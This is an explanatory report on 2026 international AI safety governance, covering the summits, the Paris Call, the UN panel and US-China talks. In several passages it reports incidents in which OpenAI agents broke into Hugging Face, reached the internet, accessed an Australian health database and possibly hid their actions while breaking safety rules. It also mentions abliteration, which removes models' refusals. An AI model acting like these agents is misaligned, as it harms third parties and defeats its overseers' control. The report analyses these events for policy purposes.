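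Early reports can also be wrong. OpenAI wrote on 21 July that its models had been trying to get the test's solutions, but METR later found that they were mainly trying to understand the scoring. People first assumed that one or two agents were involved in the attack, but the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) put the number at about 700. The EU code lets companies mark what they do not yet know and correct the rest in later updates. Even a first report that got the motive and the number of agents wrong would have given regulators a reason to ask other developers to check their own tests.

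## What have the AI summits and the Paris Call added?

The AI summits have added a promise by companies to define the risks they will not accept, a scientific report that governments share, and a network of government bodies that test models. None of these is legally binding. The Paris Call, a November 2026 declaration made outside the summit series, commits developers to having ways to shut down their models, even during training, but sets no limit on the risks they may take.

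A summit's host government chooses the guests and the agenda. The guests negotiate a text, and each decides whether to sign it. The summits have no permanent staff like the OECD officials who run the G7's reporting framework, and no regulator like the EU's AI Office. The next host can continue the previous host's work or ignore it.

A summit host can bring together governments and companies that don't belong to a common institution. Britain could invite China to the Bletchley summit without admitting it to an organization, and companies can sign texts of their own.

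| Summit | Main texts and who supported them | What it produced on frontier risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Declaration by 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Agreement that the risk is serious, a plan for government testing, and the start of the scientific report |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministers' statement by 27 countries and the EU, and commitments by 16 companies | Company promises to set risk thresholds, and a plan to link national safety institutes |
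| Paris, February 2025 | Statement by about 60 countries, without the United States or the UK | Little that was new |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Declaration by more than 80 countries and organisations, including the United States and China | Voluntary company commitments on usage data and on testing in more languages |

### From Bletchley's warning to Seoul's thresholds

At Bletchley, the United States and China both accepted that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". This did not commit them to any particular action. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading developers that governments should help test new models before and after release.

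The Seoul summit obtained more specific promises, this time from the companies. Sixteen developers, including China's Zhipu AI, accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They promised to:

- assess a model's risks throughout its life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
- set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, and monitor how close their models come to them;
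- explain how their safeguards will keep risks below those thresholds;
- decide in advance what they will do if a model reaches a threshold, and in the extreme case not develop or release it at all;
- give people inside the company the responsibility and resources to do this;
- tell the public how they are applying the commitments, and how far outsiders are involved.

They also agreed to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the Paris summit.

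Suppose a company decides that a model able to guide a novice through making a nerve agent would be intolerable. It would have to test how close its models are to that threshold, choose safeguards, and stop if the safeguards could not keep the risk below it. This requirement is stricter than the G7 code, which lets a company report without naming any point at which it would stop.

The main weakness is that each company sets its own thresholds, so it could choose one that no model is likely to reach. It should take advice from "trusted actors", such as its home government, but only as appropriate. It may also withhold details from the public if publishing them would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree that outweighs the benefit. Nobody is responsible for checking compliance, and some signatories missed the deadline for publishing a framework.

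Common thresholds would have prevented companies from choosing lenient ones. Ministers at Seoul planned to work on them and have proposals ready for the Paris summit, but the Paris statement contained none.

### Why the United States and the UK declined the Paris statement

The 2025 statement was mainly about making AI open, inclusive, ethical and sustainable. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) counted 58 signatory countries, including China and India, while the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported 60.

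The American and British objections were almost opposite. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", and that governments should put growth before safety. Computer Weekly reports that he also criticised cooperation with China and foreign rules that threaten American companies. He was objecting to the general direction of AI policy, so a few changes to the wording would probably not have met his objections.

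The British government said it agreed with much of the statement, but a spokesperson said the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal well enough with the harder questions about national security.

Not everyone accepted this explanation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was difficult to find anything in the text the government could disagree with. UKAI, a trade association, welcomed the refusal partly because it preserved the chance to work closely with American partners. The government denied that it was following the United States. In November 2026 the UK signed the Paris Call, which is mostly about security. That fits the reason the government gave in 2025, although the UK had a different prime minister by then.

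### Wider participation at New Delhi

India organised its summit around seven themes it called "chakras". One was safe and trusted AI, and most of the others were about spreading its benefits, for example through skills, science and access to computing power. The companies' new commitments were to share anonymised information on how people use AI and to improve tests in languages other than English.

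Testing in more languages is relevant to frontier risk, since a safeguard that works in English may fail in Swahili. But the New Delhi commitments did not strengthen the Seoul thresholds or assign anyone to check them.

The United States supported the New Delhi declaration a year after refusing the Paris one. Who is in government and who is hosting may matter as much as the wording, since the Paris statement, like New Delhi's, committed signatories to little, and the United States had earlier accepted much starker language about catastrophic harm at Bletchley.

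### The International AI Safety Report

The Bletchley summit's most lasting result is the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how well safeguards work. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, leads the report and also co-chaired the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter. About 100 experts contribute, and the report's advisory panel includes nominees from about 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations.

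The International AI Safety Report came out in an interim version for the Seoul summit and in full editions in January 2025 and February 2026, shortly before the next two summits. It describes the evidence and the disagreements among experts but does not recommend policies. This makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to take part. The UN's scientific panel now works under a similar rule.

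A shared review is most useful to a small country with no specialists of its own. An official in Kenya can use it to judge whether a company's claim about biological weapons has wide support, without relying on the company itself. The 2026 edition warned of an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's results in tests before release do not reliably predict how it behaves in use. This gives governments good reason to ask developers for more than test scores.

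But the report depends largely on research that companies and academics have already published, so it cannot cover what developers keep private. It also goes out of date quickly. Two shorter updates came out in late 2025 for this reason, but a reader in December 2026 would find nothing about the Hugging Face break-in in the February edition.

### The Network and its joint tests

At the Seoul summit, several governments agreed to connect the institutes they were setting up to test AI. The resulting network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members, which did not include China, were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States.

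The Network has run three joint testing exercises that show how hard it is for two laboratories to get comparable results.

The first was a 2024 pilot led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, multilingual ability and its tendency to make things up when answering from a given text.

For the second, in February 2025, members tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on topics such as privacy, violent crime and attempts to get round safeguards. The safeguards varied in strength by language and type of harm, as did the reliability of the AI models that graded the answers, measured against human graders. An institute that tested only in English, or relied only on automatic grading, could therefore conclude that a model was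 safer than it was.

The third exercise, in 2025, dealt with AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led on cybersecurity. The members mainly looked for problems in the tests themselves and did not try to rank the models. That was sensible for such a new field, but governments could not use the exercise to judge whether a particular agent was safe to release.

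These exercises relied heavily on open-weight models, which any institute can download and run. To test the leading closed models with their safeguards off, an institute needs the developer's cooperation or a legal power such as the European Commission's, and the Network has no such power.

In December 2025 the members changed the name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names. The new name reflects a narrower purpose, which is to improve the science of testing. This may make it easier for the United States to stay involved, since better tests do not oblige anyone to regulate. The Network can help governments measure how dangerous a model is, but it does not decide what level of danger is acceptable.

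### How the Paris Call came about

On 9 November 2026, Emmanuel Macron hosted a working session on AI safety on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference on international cooperation. About 50 people took part, most or all by video, according to the Élysée's *9ème édition du Forum de Paris sur la Paix* (2026). They included the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Microsoft's president and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

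After the Évian summit in June, Macron promised a "platform" on which democracies would set common standards for frontier models. The Paris Call is the closest to this so far, though one signatory, Bahrain, is not a democracy. The Dutch government published the text as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). It cites the Hiroshima AI Process, the Seoul commitments and the Évian meeting as groundwork. It also cites the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", apparently the September appeal covered in Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. France had not signed that appeal at the time of the article.

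### What the signatories promised

Governments, researchers and developers commit to setting up a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework is meant to focus on dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on risks from growing autonomy, including loss of control. The G7 digital ministers' lists had left out nuclear weapons.

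The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. This could be the most useful part of the Call, because companies' EU and G7 reports give the public few test results to compare. But the text does not specify who will run the repository or when it will open. It also does not specify who decides which findings are sensitive, so a company could publish results from the tests its model passed and withhold the rest.

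**Accountability.** The signatories commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have set or recognised, with independent evaluation, throughout a model's life. The force of this clause depends on national law, although it sounds the firmest. In France the relevant law is the AI Act, which already applies, but developers in a country without such standards have none to comply with.

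Governments also "recognize the need" for laws that make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. If an American company's AI agents disabled a Norwegian port, the port's owners would want to know whom they could sue and in which court. The Call does not settle either question or commit any government to legislate.

**Developers' duties.** Developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also commit to supporting testing by qualified outsiders where this is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with "existing practices and arrangements". Under these conditions, a company that already lets a few outsiders test its models on its own terms probably doesn't have to change its practices.

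Under the Paris Call, developers commit to having fail-safe mechanisms to restrict, pause or shut down model operations within their control, "including during training and internal use". The AI Act does not clearly cover models that a company uses only internally, so on this point the Call goes further than EU law, although it is not binding.

*Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Nichols, 2026) says the companies have committed to shutting down their systems when things go wrong. The text requires only that they have a shutdown mechanism, not that they use it in any particular situation. OpenAI paused its tests in early July but resumed them before the attack on Hugging Face, because staff had not understood what the agents were doing. A shutdown mechanism helps only if someone recognises the danger and has the authority to use it.

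The words "within their control" also leave out open-weight models that other people have downloaded. In a separate part of the Call, developers acknowledge the risk of people removing these models' safeguards, including by "abliteration", a technique that edits a model's parameters so that it stops refusing requests. They agree that it is important to address this risk while preserving the benefits of open-weight development, but they do not promise any specific step.

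Finally, developers commit to "working on" their internal governance so that responsibilities are clear, the people who hold them have enough resources, and someone independent oversees them. The EU code already requires its signatories to assign such responsibilities.

**Early warning.** All the signatories commit to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems, but they word the details more cautiously. They recognise the value of classifying incidents in the same way and of sharing timely information on serious cyber incidents, AI control incidents and "other material precursor signals of serious harm". They also see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

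The Call's mention of precursor signals goes beyond the EU code, which does not require companies to report a near miss by itself. OpenAI's discovery in May that an agent had reached the internet would fit the description well. But the Call has no deadline, list of signals or contact point, so OpenAI could have kept quiet without breaking a clear promise.

**Whistleblowers.** Governments commit to offering secure and confidential channels for employees and others to raise concerns about systemic risks without fear of legal or professional retaliation. The EU's AI Office already has such a channel. Governments elsewhere might also need to change their employment law, since a confidential channel does not stop a company from dismissing a whistleblower it identifies. In their own section, the developers only recognise the importance of reporting lines that "protect internal researchers".

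### Who signed, and which text

The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), differs from the one the Dutch government published the next morning.

| | Canadian list, 9 November | Dutch list, 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| States | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | The same six, plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK |
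| Companies | OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Sakana AI, Domyn, Black Forest Labs | The same, without Sakana AI |
| Civil society | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri | None listed |

The three extra states probably joined later, since the Canadian page describes the statement as open to new endorsements. Sakana AI's absence is harder to explain. The Japanese company may have withdrawn or been left off by mistake. The civil society groups are probably missing only because the Dutch list is limited to heads of state or government and chief executives.

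The wording differs slightly too. The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) list "verification" among the areas that need urgent results, alongside transparency, incident reporting and risk management, but the Canadian version omits it. Canada seems to have posted its copy about an hour before France did, so it may have used an earlier draft. Verification would mean checking companies' claims, which most of these voluntary schemes don't do. But the word appears only in the introduction, and none of the commitments sets out how to do it.

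The United States and China were on neither list, although Bessent took part in the meeting. Germany and Italy were also missing, so only four of the G7's seven countries had signed by 10 November. The absent developers included Google, Meta, Amazon, xAI and every Chinese company. Google, Amazon and xAI had all signed at least the safety chapter of the EU code. A shared alert system without Google or any Chinese developer would still miss many of the incidents it was meant to catch.

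### Does the Call lack force?

Stanciuc reports that the French safety group CeSIA criticised the Call as too weak, and also points out that it contains no shared limits on risk. Companies at the Seoul summit had at least promised to set their own limits and to stop if they could not stay within them. The Paris Call cites those commitments but does not repeat the promise to stop.

Earlier in 2026, CeSIA had made the broader argument in *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraints for AI") that companies and governments are bound to abandon, circumvent or ignore voluntary principles. It wanted an international body to set common "red lines", or things no developer may do, and verify that developers respect them. The model was the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets nuclear safety standards and carries out inspections. The campaign behind this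 idea, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA*, lists more than 300 prominent supporters, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award in computing.

Macron defends the Call by arguing that nobody can manage these risks alone. He said the participants had agreed on independent public assessments, better sharing of alerts and accountability for developers, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*. A voluntary text can bring companies and governments from several continents together within a day, while a treaty with inspectors would take years to negotiate and could still leave out the United States and China. Some safety groups endorsed the Call, including SaferAI and LawZero, which Bengio founded.

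CeSIA is right about the current text, since a signatory could do very little and still claim to have complied. The supporters' argument depends on what the signatories build next. A public repository of comparable test results would give customers and small governments something that neither the G7 nor the EU offers, and it could begin without the United States or China. The signatories could start with the evaluations that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have already run.

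## What can the United Nations and treaties do that the G7 and EU cannot?

The United Nations can bring the United States, China and the many countries that only use frontier models into one discussion and give them all the same evidence. A treaty can legally bind governments outside the EU. But so far, neither the UN nor a treaty has directly imposed a safety duty on a company that builds frontier models.

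### How the UN's scientific panel works

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance with a single resolution in August 2025. The panel's 40 members serve from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. They serve in a personal capacity and come from 37 countries, including Russia, Iran, Israel and Saint Kitts and Nevis. The United States, China and Germany have two members each. Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

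The panel has to report every year, whereas the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, takes six or seven years over each assessment. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* points out that this is partly so that outsiders can review the drafts. The AI panel wrote its preliminary report in about a month and a half. At the launch on 1 July, Ressa said the report's figures ran only to May, which in this field "already feels like a while ago".

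The panel does not set rules or enforce standards, according to *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study*, from the UN's information centre in Brussels (UNRIC). It also does not make policy recommendations. A journalist at the launch asked why it had not proposed an international body to check models before release. Bengio answered that recommendations would make the panel's work "very politicized" and damage its ability to provide evidence, the UN transcript shows. Ressa said the report was usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila because it made no recommendations. The drawback is that officials can learn from the report that existing safeguards are unreliable, but not which laws to pass.

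### What the panel found about frontier risk

The United Nations panel's preliminary report finds that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous AI systems are lacking, and that there is no scientific guarantee that an agent will follow its instructions. Meanwhile, agents are taking on longer jobs. The panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months, which is roughly a three- to eightfold increase per year.

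The panel is also concerned that developers design most of the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly see the results companies choose to share. Companies also set their own risk thresholds, without standard tests or outside verification. The panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which independent bodies assess. Most countries, including many rich ones, don't have the expertise to assess a frontier model.

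As a result, governments face what the panel calls an "evidence dilemma". They need evidence to choose good rules, but a government that waits for firm proof of a danger may miss its chance to prevent the harm. This is a good reason to collect evidence faster, but a weaker argument for any particular early rule, because a rule based on thin evidence can address the wrong problem.

The panel's comparison of open and closed models is useful for countries that build neither. A developer can do the most to prevent misuse when it keeps a model closed, though the panel considers even that insufficient at present, and it can do almost nothing once it publishes the weights. But a country that runs an open-weight model can keep sensitive data within its borders, and the developer cannot cut off its access. The United States' suspension of foreigners' access to Fable 5 in June gives other governments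 a reason to want that security.

### The brief on the Hugging Face break-in

The panel can also publish short briefs between annual reports. It released the first on 21 September, about two months after the break-in. In the press release for the brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio says that losing control of an AI system would take a goal the developers did not intend, enough ability to pursue that goal, and surroundings that did not prevent it. He said that all three came together in this incident.

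The panel gives two interpretations. The default is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity. The more serious one is that the way companies now train agents can give them unintended goals, which the agents may pursue by breaking safety rules they have recognised and hiding what they are doing. If the second interpretation is right, better sandboxes may not be enough, because a more capable agent could understand the safeguards and plan around them. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat the uncertainty as evidence of safety.

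Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel blamed the wrong party, because the system did what OpenAI had built it to do. They say the company gave agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced few limits, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They also warn against reading agents' messages to one another as evidence of motives, and want more attention to corporate liability.

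OpenAI's unsolvable test tasks and missed warnings support much of this, but they do not rule out a problem with how the company trained the agents. Some agents refused to join the attack, so the test conditions do not fully explain why others took part. Liability also has limits. According to the brief, it can be hard to prove what caused the harm or to define reasonable care, and the losses may be larger than one company can pay.

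### Is the panel independent?

The panel's value to governments depends on their trust, and the same critics had already questioned its independence in July. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out that the report names its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund financed by technology wealth) but does not disclose how much each gave or on what conditions. The report also contains no declarations of members' interests, and the panel's secretariat sits inside a UN technology office that has its own policy mandate.

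They say that none of this is evidence of undue influence. They do not oppose having a panel, and Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating it. Their broader complaint is about the report's method, which relies heavily on evidence from developers for claims about what AI can do, even though the report warns that developers assess their own models. They also say the report gives more space to catastrophic risk than to the everyday harms of existing systems, which matches the research interests of some prominent members, and does not explain how the panel chose its priorities.

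The panel's independence from governments is a separate problem, which divided states during the negotiations. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the bloc of developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and play a larger part in nominating its experts. Richer countries strongly opposed giving governments any such influence. Governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line, and Tucker and colleagues find it unclear whether they could filter the AI panel's work similarly. The preliminary report does state that the panel had full discretion over its content.

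The critics also complained that the report smooths over disagreement, which the co-chairs had addressed a week earlier. Ressa told reporters that the text was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. That explains the cautious wording, but readers still can't tell which findings members disputed, or why. The panel could fairly easily fix the problem of undeclared interests by publishing a declaration for each member, as the European Medicines Agency does for its experts.

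### What happened at the Global Dialogue

The panel leaves policy to the Global Dialogue, which first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. El Salvador's and Estonia's ambassadors to the UN co-chaired it, and all 193 member states could take part, along with companies, researchers and civil society. Safety was one of four themes, with the opportunities AI creates, the gap between countries that have AI and those that do not, and human rights and oversight.

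The American delegation took part at the working level. A White House science adviser stressed adoption and economic growth, while the European Commission's representative called for a credible scientific baseline and warned of a race to the bottom.

The consultations before the meeting drew more than 1,500 written submissions over six months. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most others ranked safety first.

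This split may be smaller than it looks. Capacity-building can mean training people to test models, and a government without such people has to rely on developers' own safety claims. The panel suggests national and regional safety institutes, and technical experts sent to work with regulators. Capacity-building can also mean more data centres and faster adoption, which would leave a country more exposed to a dangerous model without helping it recognise one. Governments that want both kinds should specify how much of the money is for testing.

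Experts who discussed the meeting at a Brookings event in July were mildly positive. Several saw it as the first real opportunity for governments of the global South to shape AI governance, though others found the discussion abstract. One thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions rather than write new rules.

The Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027, but the General Assembly has not authorised any later session. Unless it does, the panel will still be producing evidence in 2028 but will have no Dialogue at which to present it.

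### What states told the Security Council

The Security Council, the UN's most powerful body, can adopt decisions that bind every UN member state, which neither the G7 nor the EU can do. But any of its five permanent members can veto a decision. They include the United States and China, where most frontier developers work, so the Council cannot impose a rule on these two countries if either objects.

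On 23 September 2026, France used its month-long presidency of the UN Security Council to hold a ministerial briefing on frontier AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) calls it the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems. France argued that AI falls within the Council's responsibilities because it makes expertise in cyber, biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain.

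Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face spoke first. Their requests overlapped more than those of the states, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. OpenAI's Sam Altman also asked for a rapid system for reporting and classifying incidents, and for common standards for measuring what models can do. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed building systems that let states verify one another's compliance.

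The positions below come from *Tech leaders to UN* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report, and *Security Council Discusses AI Development and Responses to Security Risks* (Shang and Tan, 2026), a Chinese-language Xinhua report.

| State | What its representative said |
|---|---|
| France | States should write common rules within the UN, as they did for atomic energy |
| United Kingdom | Companies cannot prevent disaster alone; Britain will seek a single set of global standards when it leads the G20 in 2027 |
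| United States | Worries about control are no reason to pause AI or to constrain it with a new global structure |
| China | Development and security matter equally; countries should choose their own technology and promote open-source models |
| Russia | Human control comes first, but each state should decide on controls for itself |

The United States took the firmest position. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". President Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had proposed a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with independent oversight, that same day.

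China sounded more open to the UN, but its ambassador, Fu Cong, also warned against technology blocs and "digital hegemony", an evident criticism of the United States. Promoting open-source models would also make misuse harder to prevent. In the published accounts, neither country offered to let outsiders inspect its developers, so the French and British proposals had few commitments to build on.

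The Council returned to AI on 24 November to discuss drones and AI in warfare (Global Issues, *Security Council LIVE*, 2026). It is more familiar with weapons than with a company's safety tests.

### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe has gone further by creating a binding treaty, its 2024 convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A government that signs the convention indicates that it intends to join, and one that ratifies it takes on legal obligations to the other parties, even if it is outside Europe. By contrast, Japan could copy parts of the EU's AI Act and later repeal them without breaching any obligation to the EU.

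The convention's connection to frontier risk is less direct. It binds states, so it would normally affect developers through national law. Its title also suggests that it starts from what happens to people, as a human rights treaty does, whereas the EU's safety chapter starts from what a model can do. Both approaches would apply if an escaped AI agent copied patients' records, but a model that could help make a nerve agent and had not yet harmed anyone fits the human rights approach less easily.

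Tucker and colleagues criticise the UN panel for dwelling on how inadequate governance frameworks are instead of building on existing instruments, including this convention and the AI Act. Their advice is reasonable where the instruments address the same problem. A framework convention can also be a first step towards exact rules, as the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was. Parties to an AI treaty could in principle add a protocol on testing frontier models, though they would first have to agree on the tests.

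### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China is building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. President Xi Jinping promoted it that autumn at the summit of APEC, a forum of Pacific economies, where the United States did not attend the leaders' session. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in July 2026, and Shanghai is the provisional choice for the headquarters.

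Chinese officials describe the organisation as a platform for cooperation on innovation. They present China as a partner that will help other countries build their own AI and narrow the "intelligence gap", rather than an exclusive club. This appeals to the priority governments expressed before the Geneva meeting.

Its safety role is much less clear. At the same conference, China's economic planning agency released an action plan for AI cooperation that lists security governance as one of its eight areas. But this is a Chinese government plan, and it does not show that the new organisation will test models or collect incident reports. Speakers at the Brookings event noted that the organisation had no Western signatories and few African ones, and described it as more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. They were mostly outsiders speaking within days of the signing, so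 this is an early judgement.

The same speakers suggested that China has helped other countries more by releasing open models than through diplomacy. They also noted that Chinese AI law uses the international safety reports' categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk. A weak safety role for the new organisation would therefore not mean China ignores these risks at home.

### Does wider membership mean weaker commitments?

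The AI forums only partly fit the pattern diplomats often assume, in which a forum must choose between many members and strong commitments because each new member brings another possible objection.

| Forum or text | States | What they have accepted |
|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all 193 UN members | Discussion only |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 signatories | A new organisation, without clear safety commitments |
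| EU AI Act | 27 | Binding law on developers |
| Paris Call | 9 by 10 November 2026 | Voluntary commitments |
| G7 code | 7, plus the EU | A voluntary code |

The UN and the EU fit the expected pattern, in which smaller groups make stronger rules. The G7 and the Paris Call do not, because they have far fewer members than the EU but much weaker commitments. A small group can agree on a strong rule more easily, but only if its members want one. The EU's legislature, its regulator and its power to exclude companies from its market seem to explain the strength of its rules better than its size does.

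A group can also gain members without weakening its rules, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol did by restricting trade with outsiders. An AI group that used a similar approach would need the United States or China among its early members, because without either it would have few frontier models to withhold from outsiders.

Another way to avoid the trade-off is to ask many states for a firm commitment on one narrow point, such as Amodei's proposed ban on AI-made biological weapons. Almost every government could accept the aim, but checking compliance would be much harder because it would require looking inside companies and laboratories.

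### Risks without a say

Fairness is the strongest argument for wide membership. According to the UN panel, countries of the global South are disproportionately vulnerable to misuse because they are less able to resist attacks and recover from them. Models are also more likely to produce unsafe answers in languages with little training data than in English. The panel gives the example of an AI-powered scam in East Africa that uses mobile money platforms and local languages, which safeguards designed for American users might not catch. A Kenyan official is more likely than a G7 minister to think of testing safeguards against such a scam.

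Altman made a related argument when he told the Security Council that the most important decisions about AI "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

The main objection is that taking part in negotiations gives a country little control over a company based elsewhere. All 193 UN member states could agree that developers should test in Swahili, and a developer could still ignore them. Wider participation may also shift attention from frontier safety to access and development, as the consultation results suggest. But governments have good reasons to want both, and probably few would join an agreement that offered them nothing on access.

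Rich countries outside the G7 and EU have the same problem. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation. The EU code would require developers to report a serious incident to the EU, but not to Australia. The Global Dialogue has no reporting procedure. The shared system that Bengio and Altman requested could fill this gap without requiring states to agree first on which models are too dangerous to release.

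## How do direct deals between powers and proposed binding limits compare?

In 2026 the United States and China agreed to discuss AI risks and set up a way to tell each other about incidents. They have published no limits on what their developers may build. Campaigners and researchers have proposed such limits, in one case with inspectors and penalties, but neither government has accepted them.

### What each side said in September and November

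The United States and China had held no official talks on AI safety for about two years, according to *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026). Talks resumed in September 2026, around the time of President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. President Trump publicly rejected AI guardrails that same week, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

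Each government published its own summary of the visit. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists AI seventh of eight items in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) and gives it three sentences. The White House fact sheet, which Berkowitz (2026) describes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, matches the Chinese item on the main points.

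| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| September, talks | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, to meet again by November | An "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, to meet again in November |
| September, incidents | A communication channel | A communication channel |
| September, name of the technology | Both sides will call it "super intelligence" | "AI" throughout |
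| November, safety | Trump: both leaders want some "joint guardrails" | Xi: the two countries should coordinate more against AI safety risks |
| November, human control | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent: humans must be involved in military decisions | Xi: AI must always remain under human control |

The September agreement is therefore in writing, though only in outline. The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, but the results of that meeting are harder to establish. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) mentions "joint guardrails", but Trump gave no details of them. Bessent described the military understanding in a television interview the day after the meeting, but Voice of America reported that month that no written statement released after the talks included it.

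AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent speaking first of humans being involved in "any military decisions", then of no "major military operation" starting without a human. An AI system that decided by itself to fire on a single truck would violate the first version but perhaps not the second. It is also unclear whether an officer who approved the mission hours earlier would count as "involved". Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

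China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't settle the matter because it quotes nothing from either leader about military AI. Xi's remark about human control could cover weapons, but it could equally be about chatbots. The American government could record its version in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which Trump in June ordered officials to update within 90 days.

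### What private talks can achieve

The Shenzhen understanding scores close to zero on obligation, precision and delegation. Nobody outside the two governments can tell whether either has kept it, and because there is no agreed text, even they might disagree in good faith. By contrast, anyone can read the G7 code and notice when a company stops reporting.

Private talks are still useful in ways that public forums are not. Before Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Officials may be more willing to tell a counterpart about a failed test than to publish the result. They can also discuss military systems, which the EU's AI Act excludes.

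Such talks don't require much trust. The University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the United States has a national security interest in them even if it doesn't trust China, share frontier models with it or slow its own development. In September, Thorbecke set a similarly modest test. Thorbecke said each side should learn what the other fears and how it is responding, and both should keep the talks separate from their economic contest.

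They have not managed the second part. The September summit also dealt with tariffs, rare earths and coal. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips. Bessent said competition would not affect the military understanding. He also called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use. Before the talks, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster had warned that safety discussions could become another attempt to contain China. The new chip rules probably made that warning seem more plausible in Beijing.

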